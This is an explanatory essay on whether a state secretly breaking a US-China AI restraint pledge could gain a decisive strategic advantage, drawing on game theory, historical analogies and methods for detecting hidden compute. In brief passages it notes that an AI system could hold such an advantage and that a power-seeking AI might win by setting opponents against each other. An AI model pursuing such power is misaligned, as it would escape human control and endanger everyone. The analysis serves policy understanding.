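# Whether a Secret AI Lead Could Confer a Decisive Strategic Advantage

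## The argument that a hidden AI lead would make restraint too dangerous

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and people who fear where the technology is heading sometimes propose that the two agree to hold back their most advanced systems. Any arms agreement raises the worry that the other side will cheat, but cheating on an AI treaty could be more dangerous than secretly building some extra missiles. The cheater might end up with machines that do AI research, and so with an advantage that grows by itself until the honest party can no longer resist. If that is right, no state can safely keep such an agreement.

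Suppose the two governments pledge not to train any AI system above an agreed size for five years. Each hands over a list of its large data centres, and inspectors visit them. One government leaves a site off its list, perhaps a hall full of chips inside a military base, and staffs it with a few hundred engineers sworn to secrecy. The country's AI companies keep selling the same products. Within a year, the secret project passes the agreed limit and puts thousands of copies of the new system to work on designing its successor. The other government finds out in the third year, which, according to the argument, is too late for the discovery to help.

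Either country could play either part. Both have secret military programmes, capable engineers and reasons to distrust the other.

### What the two states would be restraining

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the process that sets them. A computer repeatedly runs the model on huge quantities of text and other data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. "Frontier" training means training the most capable models of the day.

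Compute means both the calculations AI requires and the chips that perform them. It matters to any agreement because chips need buildings, electricity and cooling, all of which an inspector can look for. A limit on hardware still leaves a gap, because a better algorithm fits on a memory stick, and engineers who double the efficiency of their algorithms get twice as much out of the same chips. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency.

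An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor or other computers, to work through a task in many steps instead of answering a single question. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, in which a researcher writes code, runs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. When AI systems do this work themselves, it is called automated AI research.

A pledge of restraint is a state's promise to stay below some limit on advanced AI. The limit might apply to the size of training runs, the number of chips in one place, military uses, or the use of AI agents in AI research. Some of these limits would be easier to check than others. A giant training run draws a lot of power for months, whereas agents doing research could run on the same chips that serve ordinary customers, and the two uses might look much alike from outside the building.

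A lead can be measured in capability or in time. The capability lead is how much more one side's best AI can do than its rival's at the same moment. The time lead is how many months the rival would need to reach the leader's current level. A six-month lead can mean a larger gap in capability when AI improves faster, so the capability lead can grow while the time lead stays the same. A lead is secret when the rival does not know that it exists or misjudges its size.

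### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The cheating state can keep its lead secret for long enough to matter.
2. Automated AI research makes the lead grow in the meantime.
3. The complying state can neither catch up nor stop the project once it learns the truth.
4. The cheating state can convert its lead into economic or military dominance.
5. The complying state's loss would therefore be so large that defecting is always the safer choice.

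The claim about growth is the most purely technological of the five, and facts about the US or Chinese governments can't settle it. It depends on how much of AI research can be automated, and on whether progress then speeds up or is limited by another shortage, such as too few chips for experiments.

Secrecy and catching up depend mainly on what states do. How long a project stays hidden depends on spies, defectors and satellite images, as well as on how much electricity it needs. Once it is discovered, the complying state's options depend on the chips and engineers it still has, what it can steal, and how far it would go to stop its rival by force. Converting an AI lead into a strategic advantage depends on both technology and politics. Even if a model designs a better drone, the state still has to manufacture it in large numbers, and its government may not want to fight a war that its army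 could win.

The last premise is a value judgment. Two analysts who agreed on every fact could still disagree about it, because they would have to weigh domination by a rival against the dangers of an unrestrained race, including war and the loss of human control over the AI.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. If inspectors would catch a hidden project within weeks, the complying state can respond while the gap is small. If the lead does not grow, the cheating state gains little beyond its head start. If the follower can close the gap or shut the project down, the lead is temporary. If better AI does not turn into power over other states, the lead is a commercial problem. A reader who gave each of the first four premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all four together a probability of about 41%.

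These premises are not really independent, though. Very fast growth would make several of them easier to satisfy at once, since a project is easier to hide for three months than for three years, and a rival has less time to react. But meeting one premise can also make another harder to meet. A larger project grows faster but uses more chips, power and people, any of which may give it away. Converting the lead into economic or military power is even harder to do in secret, because an industrial boom or a new class of weapon is hard to miss. A cheating state would have to become safe before its success was visible, or become so strong so quickly that visibility no longer mattered.

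A defender of the argument can reply that the chain does not have to be likely, because even a one-in-twenty chance of national subjugation may be too much to accept. That is a fair point, and it is why the fifth premise matters so much. But racing also carries small chances of enormous losses, and the same reasoning applies to them. Calling racing "always safer" is a strong claim, because the danger of being cheated would have to outweigh everything that counts against racing, for any pledge and any level of inspection. The weaker conclusion that no state should rely on a pledge it cannot check requires much weaker assumptions.

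### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard game theory model for promises that both parties have a motive to break. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The numbers in the table rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking listed first.

| | China restrains its AI | China secretly does not |
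|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains its AI** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The United States secretly does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China keeps the pledge, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If China cheats, the United States gets 2 by cheating and 1 by complying. The United States therefore does better by cheating whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both states cheat and receive 2 each, although each would have received 3 if both had kept the pledge.

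People and governments face situations like this all the time and often cooperate anyway, largely because they will deal with each other again and can punish a cheat the next time. If the hidden-lead argument is right, that remedy is unavailable, because once one state dominates another, the weaker state cannot punish it later. The 1 in the table also stands for the loss of independence, so the drop from 2 to 1 may be far greater than the drop from 3 to 2.

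The table's rankings, in which each state prefers dominance to mutual restraint, are themselves an assumption. A government that feared an AI race more than it wanted to win one would rank mutual restraint first. The game would then be a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which a player does best by cooperating if it expects its partner to cooperate too.

### Who believes it and who doubts it

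Most advocates make only part of the argument. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined its end point, a "decisive strategic advantage", as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated AI research could speed up progress so sharply that a modest lead would decide a military contest. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, holds a milder view close to the fifth premise. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said in November 2026 that keeping the American technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

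Among the doubters, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would weaken the claims about growth and conversion. Corentin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that states which take the stakes seriously face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation can go on alongside competition.

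The United States and China distrust each other. Each sees the other as the obstacle to a common approach to AI safety, according to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), published a week before the two presidents met in Washington.

### Where the talks between the two governments stand

The United States and China have not pledged to slow or cap their AI. As of early December 2026, they have a dialogue and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also have an understanding about military decisions, but neither country has spelled it out.

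American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the new talks, calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached, and notes that the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks.

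China and the US first held the new dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides at the New York talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The formal announcement came shortly after this first exchange, following Xi's state visit to Washington that same week.

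The announcement exists in two versions. The White House named a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the next exchange would come "by November 2026". The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and has the next exchange "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the dialogue's title is not a sign that the governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual, much narrower sense of AI that far exceeds human ability.

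Both texts also provide for a channel through which each side can alert the other to AI incidents. Some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it is not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A working channel could stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it would do little about a hidden project, since a cheating state would be unlikely to report itself.

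In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan involves no commitment to slow AI development.

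Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reports the interview, also quotes him saying the same day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to suppress the technology. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

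The more specific result came from Bessent the next day. By his account, as AsiaOne reported it, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). This is the closest the two have come to a pledge of restraint, but it would be hard to check, because whether an officer really weighed a decision or only pressed a button depends on software and habits inside a command post that the other side cannot enter.

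It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would itself advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have replaced a separate session. Five days after the summit, Caixin's commentary on what the talks should cover next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still had a caption describing the next dialogue as due that month. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also need to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

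## What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

Almost any secret lead in AI would benefit a cheating state, but the argument against restraint holds only if the lead would let that state dominate the one that kept its word. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, "a level of technological and other advantages" great enough for "complete world domination". A company, a government or an AI system could hold such an advantage.

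The lead does not have to be purely technological, since money, geography, allies and luck all count as "other advantages". The definition sets no minimum duration and no limit on the harm the winner may suffer, but later writers have added both. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a version in which the state must also be able to hold its position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects the views of believers in AI dominance, who expect the winner to neutralise its opponents with little or no harm to itself. A state that could conquer the world only by losing its own ten largest cities might meet Bostrom's definition, but few governments would feel free to act on such an advantage.

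The hidden-lead argument also doesn't require world domination. If the United States could disarm China but not Russia, it would not control the world, but China would still have lost its independence. Likewise, the United States would have lost its independence if China could subdue it and nobody else. A state deciding whether to keep a pledge needs to know whether a cheater could dominate that state.

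### Lesser advantages

A first-mover advantage is a head start that brings temporary gains. The first country with a better AI model might sell it around the world, write software more cheaply and discover drugs sooner. Its rivals would be poorer than they might have been, but they would still govern themselves. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that losing a race is much less frightening if the winner cannot dominate the losers, who may eventually catch up.

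Military superiority is not enough either. The United States had far better weapons than North Vietnam or the Taliban and still failed to impose its will on them. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power is even harder to achieve, because the target may have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Patell and Guest note that a decisive strategic advantage would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a level the attacker could accept.

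A state can also have a monopoly on a powerful new weapon and still lack a decisive advantage. It may have too few weapons or no reliable way to deliver them, and a rival may soon build its own. The United States faced all three problems after 1945.

### Having the power and using it

A state could have the power to dominate others without ever using it. Patell and Guest say a state "tramples" another country when it uses such power to threaten that country's survival. They ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not trample them even if it could.

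They think it would be hard, for two main reasons. A promise may mean little once the government that made it is too powerful for anyone to punish. Governments also change, and even the officials who made the promise may want different things once they could achieve dominance. A Chinese government trying to reassure Washington would have the same problems.

Rivals therefore have reason to fear the capacity itself, and may fear it even if a private company owns the AI. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might even start a war to prevent it.

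A government may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that its rival is close to one, or that the rival would use it. Each doubt makes a preventive war harder to justify and the rival's promise of restraint easier to accept. If the government expects the advantage to be temporary, the promise only has to hold until the government catches up.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Many people picture a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. The finish line would be a level of AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker systems, even a rival only slightly behind.

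Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any fixed level of AI capability would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that very advanced AI might well let a state dominate a rival that had only today's systems, but perhaps not a rival that was only slightly behind. In their example, today's best AI is at level 1, higher levels are more advanced, and the leader might need to be at level 30 while its competitor is at level 15. By the same reasoning, a competitor at level 29 would have AI almost as good as the leader's at hacking, planning and designing weapons, and could probably defend itself.

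The levels are only an illustration, since nobody knows how to number real systems this way. One step could also matter much more than the others, for instance if it let a state locate every enemy nuclear submarine. Still, under this argument, the question is how large the gap is rather than who gets there first.

The faster AI improves, the more levels ahead a given time lead puts a state. A six-month lead amounts to one level if AI improves by two levels a year, and fifteen if it improves by thirty. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises a related point from Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. If progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts just behind the leader may be far behind by the time the leader reaches superintelligence.

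The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that progress does not have to be sudden for one side to win. He imagined AI developing like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. Drawing on military history, he suggested that the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910, and noted that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough at the faster pace, and technology projects often have leads of that size.

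Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and his comparisons are guesses. More seriously, he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose two countries each discover 100 ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that its rival lacks, which puts it three years ahead. If both countries speed up to 1,000 ideas a year and the gap stays at 300, the lead shrinks to less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to widen the gap to 3,000 ideas.

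Whether the leader can keep its lead depends on how much of its progress is private. If both sides keep all their discoveries to themselves, Kokotajlo says, they are like two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most discoveries are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if someone could keep it.

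If a state secretly broke a pledge not to accelerate, it would publish nothing while the complying state kept to the agreed limit. The cheating state's lead could then grow in time as well as in ideas until someone discovered it. Kokotajlo's correction is therefore less reassuring for a state bound by a pledge than for companies that race in the open.

States are also better placed than companies to turn a lead into dominance. In a dissenting note in Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump unlikely. But he was much less sceptical about major powers, and agreed with Kokotajlo that one of them might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily.

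### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

Sole possession of a revolutionary weapon is not enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years without gaining such an advantage.

The United States had very few bombs at first. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives totals of 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, rising from 6 to 235, but the department's are the official ones. In both series, most of the bombs were added in the last two years.

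Aircraft were scarce too. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command, which was responsible for nuclear bombing, had only 22 B-29s that could carry the weapon, according to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026). Its crews had poor information about where their targets were and would have had to fly one-way missions to reach some of them. One war plan assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available when the country had about half that many. The government did not decide to build a strong atomic striking force until the end of 1947 (Moody, 1995, *Building a Strategic Air Force*), when more than half of the monopoly had passed.

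Secrecy partly caused the planners' mistake. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. If an American senator could not tell, a foreign government might easily have guessed too high, so secrecy can make an advantage look larger than it is as well as hide it.

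American leaders tried to use the bomb as a threat. In London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The conference ended without agreement. The next year the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which Molotov rejected as a way to secure a "veiled monopoly" for the Americans, according to American Scientist. The Soviet Union kept its hold on Eastern Europe and continued building its own bomb.

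The monopoly may have made Moscow more careful. During the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western half of the city but did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied it, and some scholars attribute this restraint to fear of the bomb. But deterring an attack on an airlift is much less than controlling another country.

In the discussion under Grace's guide, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe.

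A secret study from 1949 mostly supports the second reader. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had asked a committee of officers what would happen if the air force carried out its current war plan, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 urban areas in about a month. The committee's report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues), assumed that every bomb would reach its target, yet predicted that Soviet industrial capacity would fall by only 30 to 40%, and not permanently. Up to 2.7 million people would die, but the Soviet government would not surrender because of the bombing alone, and most of its people would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though fuel shortages would gradually weaken it.

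The committee looked only at the opening attack, and it considered the bomb a major military asset. In a longer war, the United States could have kept building bombs while the Soviet Union had none, so it might eventually have won. But its allies would have been occupied first, and it would have had to fight for an uncertain time against a country that was close to having its own bomb.

The will to do any of this was also weak. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war was widespread among American planners, but striking first went against a powerful national ideal, and leaders were often cryptic when they argued for it. Limited will is hard to separate from limited capacity here, because a government that had wanted such a war might have built more bombs sooner.

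The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, ending the American nuclear monopoly. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, a much stronger force than it had had for most of the monopoly. The Soviet Union later matched other American advances, including the hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) argues that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it.

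The four-year US monopoly on nuclear weapons was a large military advantage, but it was probably never decisive over the Soviet Union. Japan surrendered days after the atomic bombings, but it had already lost most of its navy, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. The same weapon gives a much larger advantage over a country that has few other options.

### The Spanish conquests in the Americas

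Believers in AI dominance sometimes use a much more lopsided example. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues quoted in Amadori and colleagues' work, compares a nation that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. One reader of Grace's guide argued that two such victories could not both be flukes. Others replied that, besides having steel and horses, the Spaniards had taken rulers hostage, brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and gained many local allies who hated the ruling empires.

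Kokotajlo answered that the local allies did not weaken the comparison, because an AI seeking power might also win by setting its opponents against each other. Bostrom's phrase "other advantages" can cover both this and disease. If we count everything on the Spanish side, the advantage was decisive over both empires, and Spanish rule lasted about three centuries. It was not decisive over the world, because Spain never came close to dominating France or the Ottoman Empire.

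The example also shows how hard it can be to recognise a decisive advantage beforehand. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed many of his men, and an observer that summer might reasonably have expected him to lose. But the example tells us little about the United States and China, because the Aztecs and Incas had never seen a European army, whereas the two modern rivals study each other constantly, use much the same technology and have nuclear weapons.

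### Britain in the Industrial Revolution

Britain is a closer match for a state with an early lead in a technology that affects everything. It industrialised first and tried to keep its methods at home. Parliament banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Kokotajlo notes that the bans failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and know-how. He thinks AI projects would leak less because a single organisation is easier to seal than an entire economy.

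Britain's advantage over countries without modern industry could be overwhelming. Britain came to rule India, and after the First Opium War of 1839–42 it forced China to open ports and give up Hong Kong. But it could not rule China or dominate France, Russia or the United States. The leading powers also restrained one another, so each might have conquered more territory if the others had allowed it.

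Britain's lead lasted for decades, which is long by the standards of AI. Yet by 1900 the United States and Germany both produced more steel. A decisive economic advantage would have required a lead that reinforced itself and kept widening until followers could no longer restore the balance. Instead, Britain's methods spread and the followers grew faster.

### Judging an AI lead

In each of these cases the outcome depended on how large the gap was, how long it lasted and what the weaker side could still do. The same three questions apply to a secret AI lead:

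- **Size of the gap.** How much more can the cheating state do than the complying state, in the abilities that would decide a conflict? A higher score on an AI benchmark is not enough if both sides have equally good missiles and factories.
- **Duration.** Does the lead last longer than the cheating state needs to turn it into weapons, wealth or political control? It must also last until the other side can no longer reverse the result.
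- **The rival's remaining options.** Can the complying state still retaliate, catch up, steal the technology, sabotage the project or find allies? One good option may be enough to make domination too costly.

Whether an AI lead is decisive depends jointly on how long it lasts, how quickly it can be turned into military power, and whether the rival can retaliate. Suppose China secretly gains a one-year lead, and its new AI could design weapons that would defeat the United States. If China needs two years to build the weapons, and the United States can copy the AI after one year, China has a large advantage but not a decisive one. If the United States cannot copy the AI and cannot retaliate once the weapons are ready, a much smaller gap in AI might be decisive.

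## How long an AI lead could stay secret

A state that breaks its pledge might hide a building full of chips, a powerful model inside a publicly known laboratory, or an idea that lets existing chips do more. A satellite has a fair chance of spotting the building. The model and the idea would be harder to find, because the model would fit on a hard drive in a data centre that inspectors may already have visited, and the idea could fit on a page.

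### A hidden facility

Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, which makes the chips easier to track than data or algorithms. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because every frontier developer needs it.

Researchers usually measure AI hardware in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. The paper concludes that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, though outsiders could not rule one out with full confidence.

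According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such a site would draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites might also spot the cooling equipment, the power supply or the long construction work. But the world already had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, so a large power draw is only a reason to look more closely. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after two years the same computing would need only about 50 megawatts.

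Spies, whistleblowers and careless employees can also reveal a secret project, and so can records of what it buys. Even armies leave such records. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

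Outsiders can therefore learn a lot without spies, but nobody is sure how many chips have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with direct evidence for nearly 300,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total supply, including computing rented from abroad, at 1.8 to 4.8 million. The difference between the low and high ends of that range would fill thirty sites of 100,000 chips each. An inspector who doesn't know how many chips a country started with can't tell whether its declaration is complete.

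American chips are easier to account for, since five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But the United States might be able to cheat without a secret building. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United States could therefore hide as much computing as Horinger has by misreporting how it used that share of Colossus 2. China would have a harder time hiding the same amount, because Huawei's best chips need more power than Nvidia's to do the same work.

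### A hidden capability inside a known laboratory

AI companies already use their best models internally before releasing them. A company, or a government that controls one, could stop releasing new models. The company would keep its buildings, staff and older products, so outsiders would see little change.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI research could accelerate enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the new systems began to act in the outside world. The paper reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They disagreed widely about whether automated AI research would lead to very fast progress, but broadly agreed that it could, and that the result might be a major strategic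 surprise.

The workshop suggested several warning signs:

- a growing gap between the models a company uses and the ones it sells
- a shift in research spending from staff to computing
- fewer jobs for junior engineers
- larger tasks handed to AI, with less human review

Most of these signs would appear late. For example, a company might sideline its engineers months before it changed its hiring. Outsiders also depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose, and a government that wanted to hide a lead could tell its companies to disclose nothing.

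Even full access might not settle the matter. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect an explosion in AI capabilities and people who expect a plateau can each explain away evidence against their view. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives a recent example in its 2026 report on automated AI research. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Experts can disagree even about models that are being openly tested, so a foreign intelligence service could easily misjudge one it has never seen.

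The same problem affects estimates of who is ahead. IFP says Chinese models have historically trailed the frontier by around eight months. That figure covers only the models outsiders can examine, so it would be wrong if either country kept a much better model secret.

IFP wants American intelligence agencies to watch Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders and chip companies more closely, and to bring their China technology specialists together in one organisation. It also wants American laboratories to improve their security, partly by misleading foreign spies. Both proposals make sense for the United States, but the second would leave China knowing less about American AI and give it more reason to doubt that Washington was keeping its word.

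### A hidden algorithmic insight

Satellites can't detect a better training method, so the only signs are indirect, such as researchers who stop publishing, experts who take jobs they can't discuss, or a laboratory that gets more out of its chips than outsiders can explain.

A halt in publishing can reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Such a halt would be harder to notice in AI, because companies have already become more secretive. IFP notes that OpenAI published the design, training method and data of its GPT-3 model in 2020, and that Google released detailed research on how models improve with scale in 2022. Both companies now disclose far less.

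*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research itself. Some are meant to detect covert projects, while others monitor high-risk organisations, check how known chips are used or try to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. The ranking within each group is an informal judgment of benefits and drawbacks, not an estimate of how often each method would detect a violation.

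An algorithmic insight is the easiest secret to hide but also the easiest to lose, since one departing researcher can take it with them and a rival may discover it independently. It is also of little use until a state trains a model with it, which requires chips in either a secret facility or a known laboratory.

### How much compute still reveals

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. His account is a reason to doubt that very capable models need very large training runs, which is the assumption behind many proposed agreements to limit the size of those runs.

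An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 100,000 chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month, and 30,000 chips would take a little over three months. A site with 30,000 H100s would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is large but not unusual for a data centre. California's SB 53 classes a model as "frontier" if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty that banned only runs above that level would have allowed most of the Claude models that Kaplan describes.

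Daley (2026), a professor at Western University in Canada, also points out in *Proving the Negative* that some models gain new abilities when they spend more computing time on each answer, with no new training run for anyone to detect. He still thinks a limit on training compute is defensible in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But he doesn't expect training compute to remain a good proxy for capability.

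Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test many ideas that fail before the final training run, as well as for the run itself, and a project that automated its research would also need chips to run its AI agents. The total amount of hardware is therefore a better guide to how fast a secret project could improve than to how good its current model is. A project with only a small hidden site might have an excellent model but too few chips to develop the next one easily.

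### The price of secrecy

A secret facility can use only the chips that its government can keep secret. At around $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, which either government could afford. It would be harder to buy newer chips every year without anyone noticing.

A secret project also has to limit its staff. Suppose each employee has a 0.5% chance per year of revealing the project, whether by defecting, talking to a journalist or leaving a laptop on a train. A team of 50 would have a 78% chance of getting through a year without a leak, but a team of 300 would have only a 22% chance. The 0.5% is invented, and people in a closed military town might be far more discreet. Still, each extra employee makes a leak more likely, even as they help the project get more done. If AI agents can replace most of the engineers, the project can keep its staff small, and the risk of a leak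 falls sharply.

Commercial laboratories use revenue from customers to buy more chips, and customers also find faults and supply examples of real work. A secret project has neither benefit. Toner and colleagues suggest that even a company with fully automated AI research might lack the data to make its systems useful in other fields. A secret project would have the same problem and could not send engineers to many factories to collect the data.

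A state that hides a capability inside a known company avoids most of these difficulties. The company can keep selling its older models, hiring staff and buying chips openly. The weakness of this approach is that inspectors know where to find the company and thousands of people may work there.

### The covert project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed public plan for a pledge of this kind, and it is designed to make cheating too slow to matter. In this book-length scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. They make AI research public and open their data centres to each other's inspectors. The scenario, called "Plan A", is a recommendation rather than a forecast.

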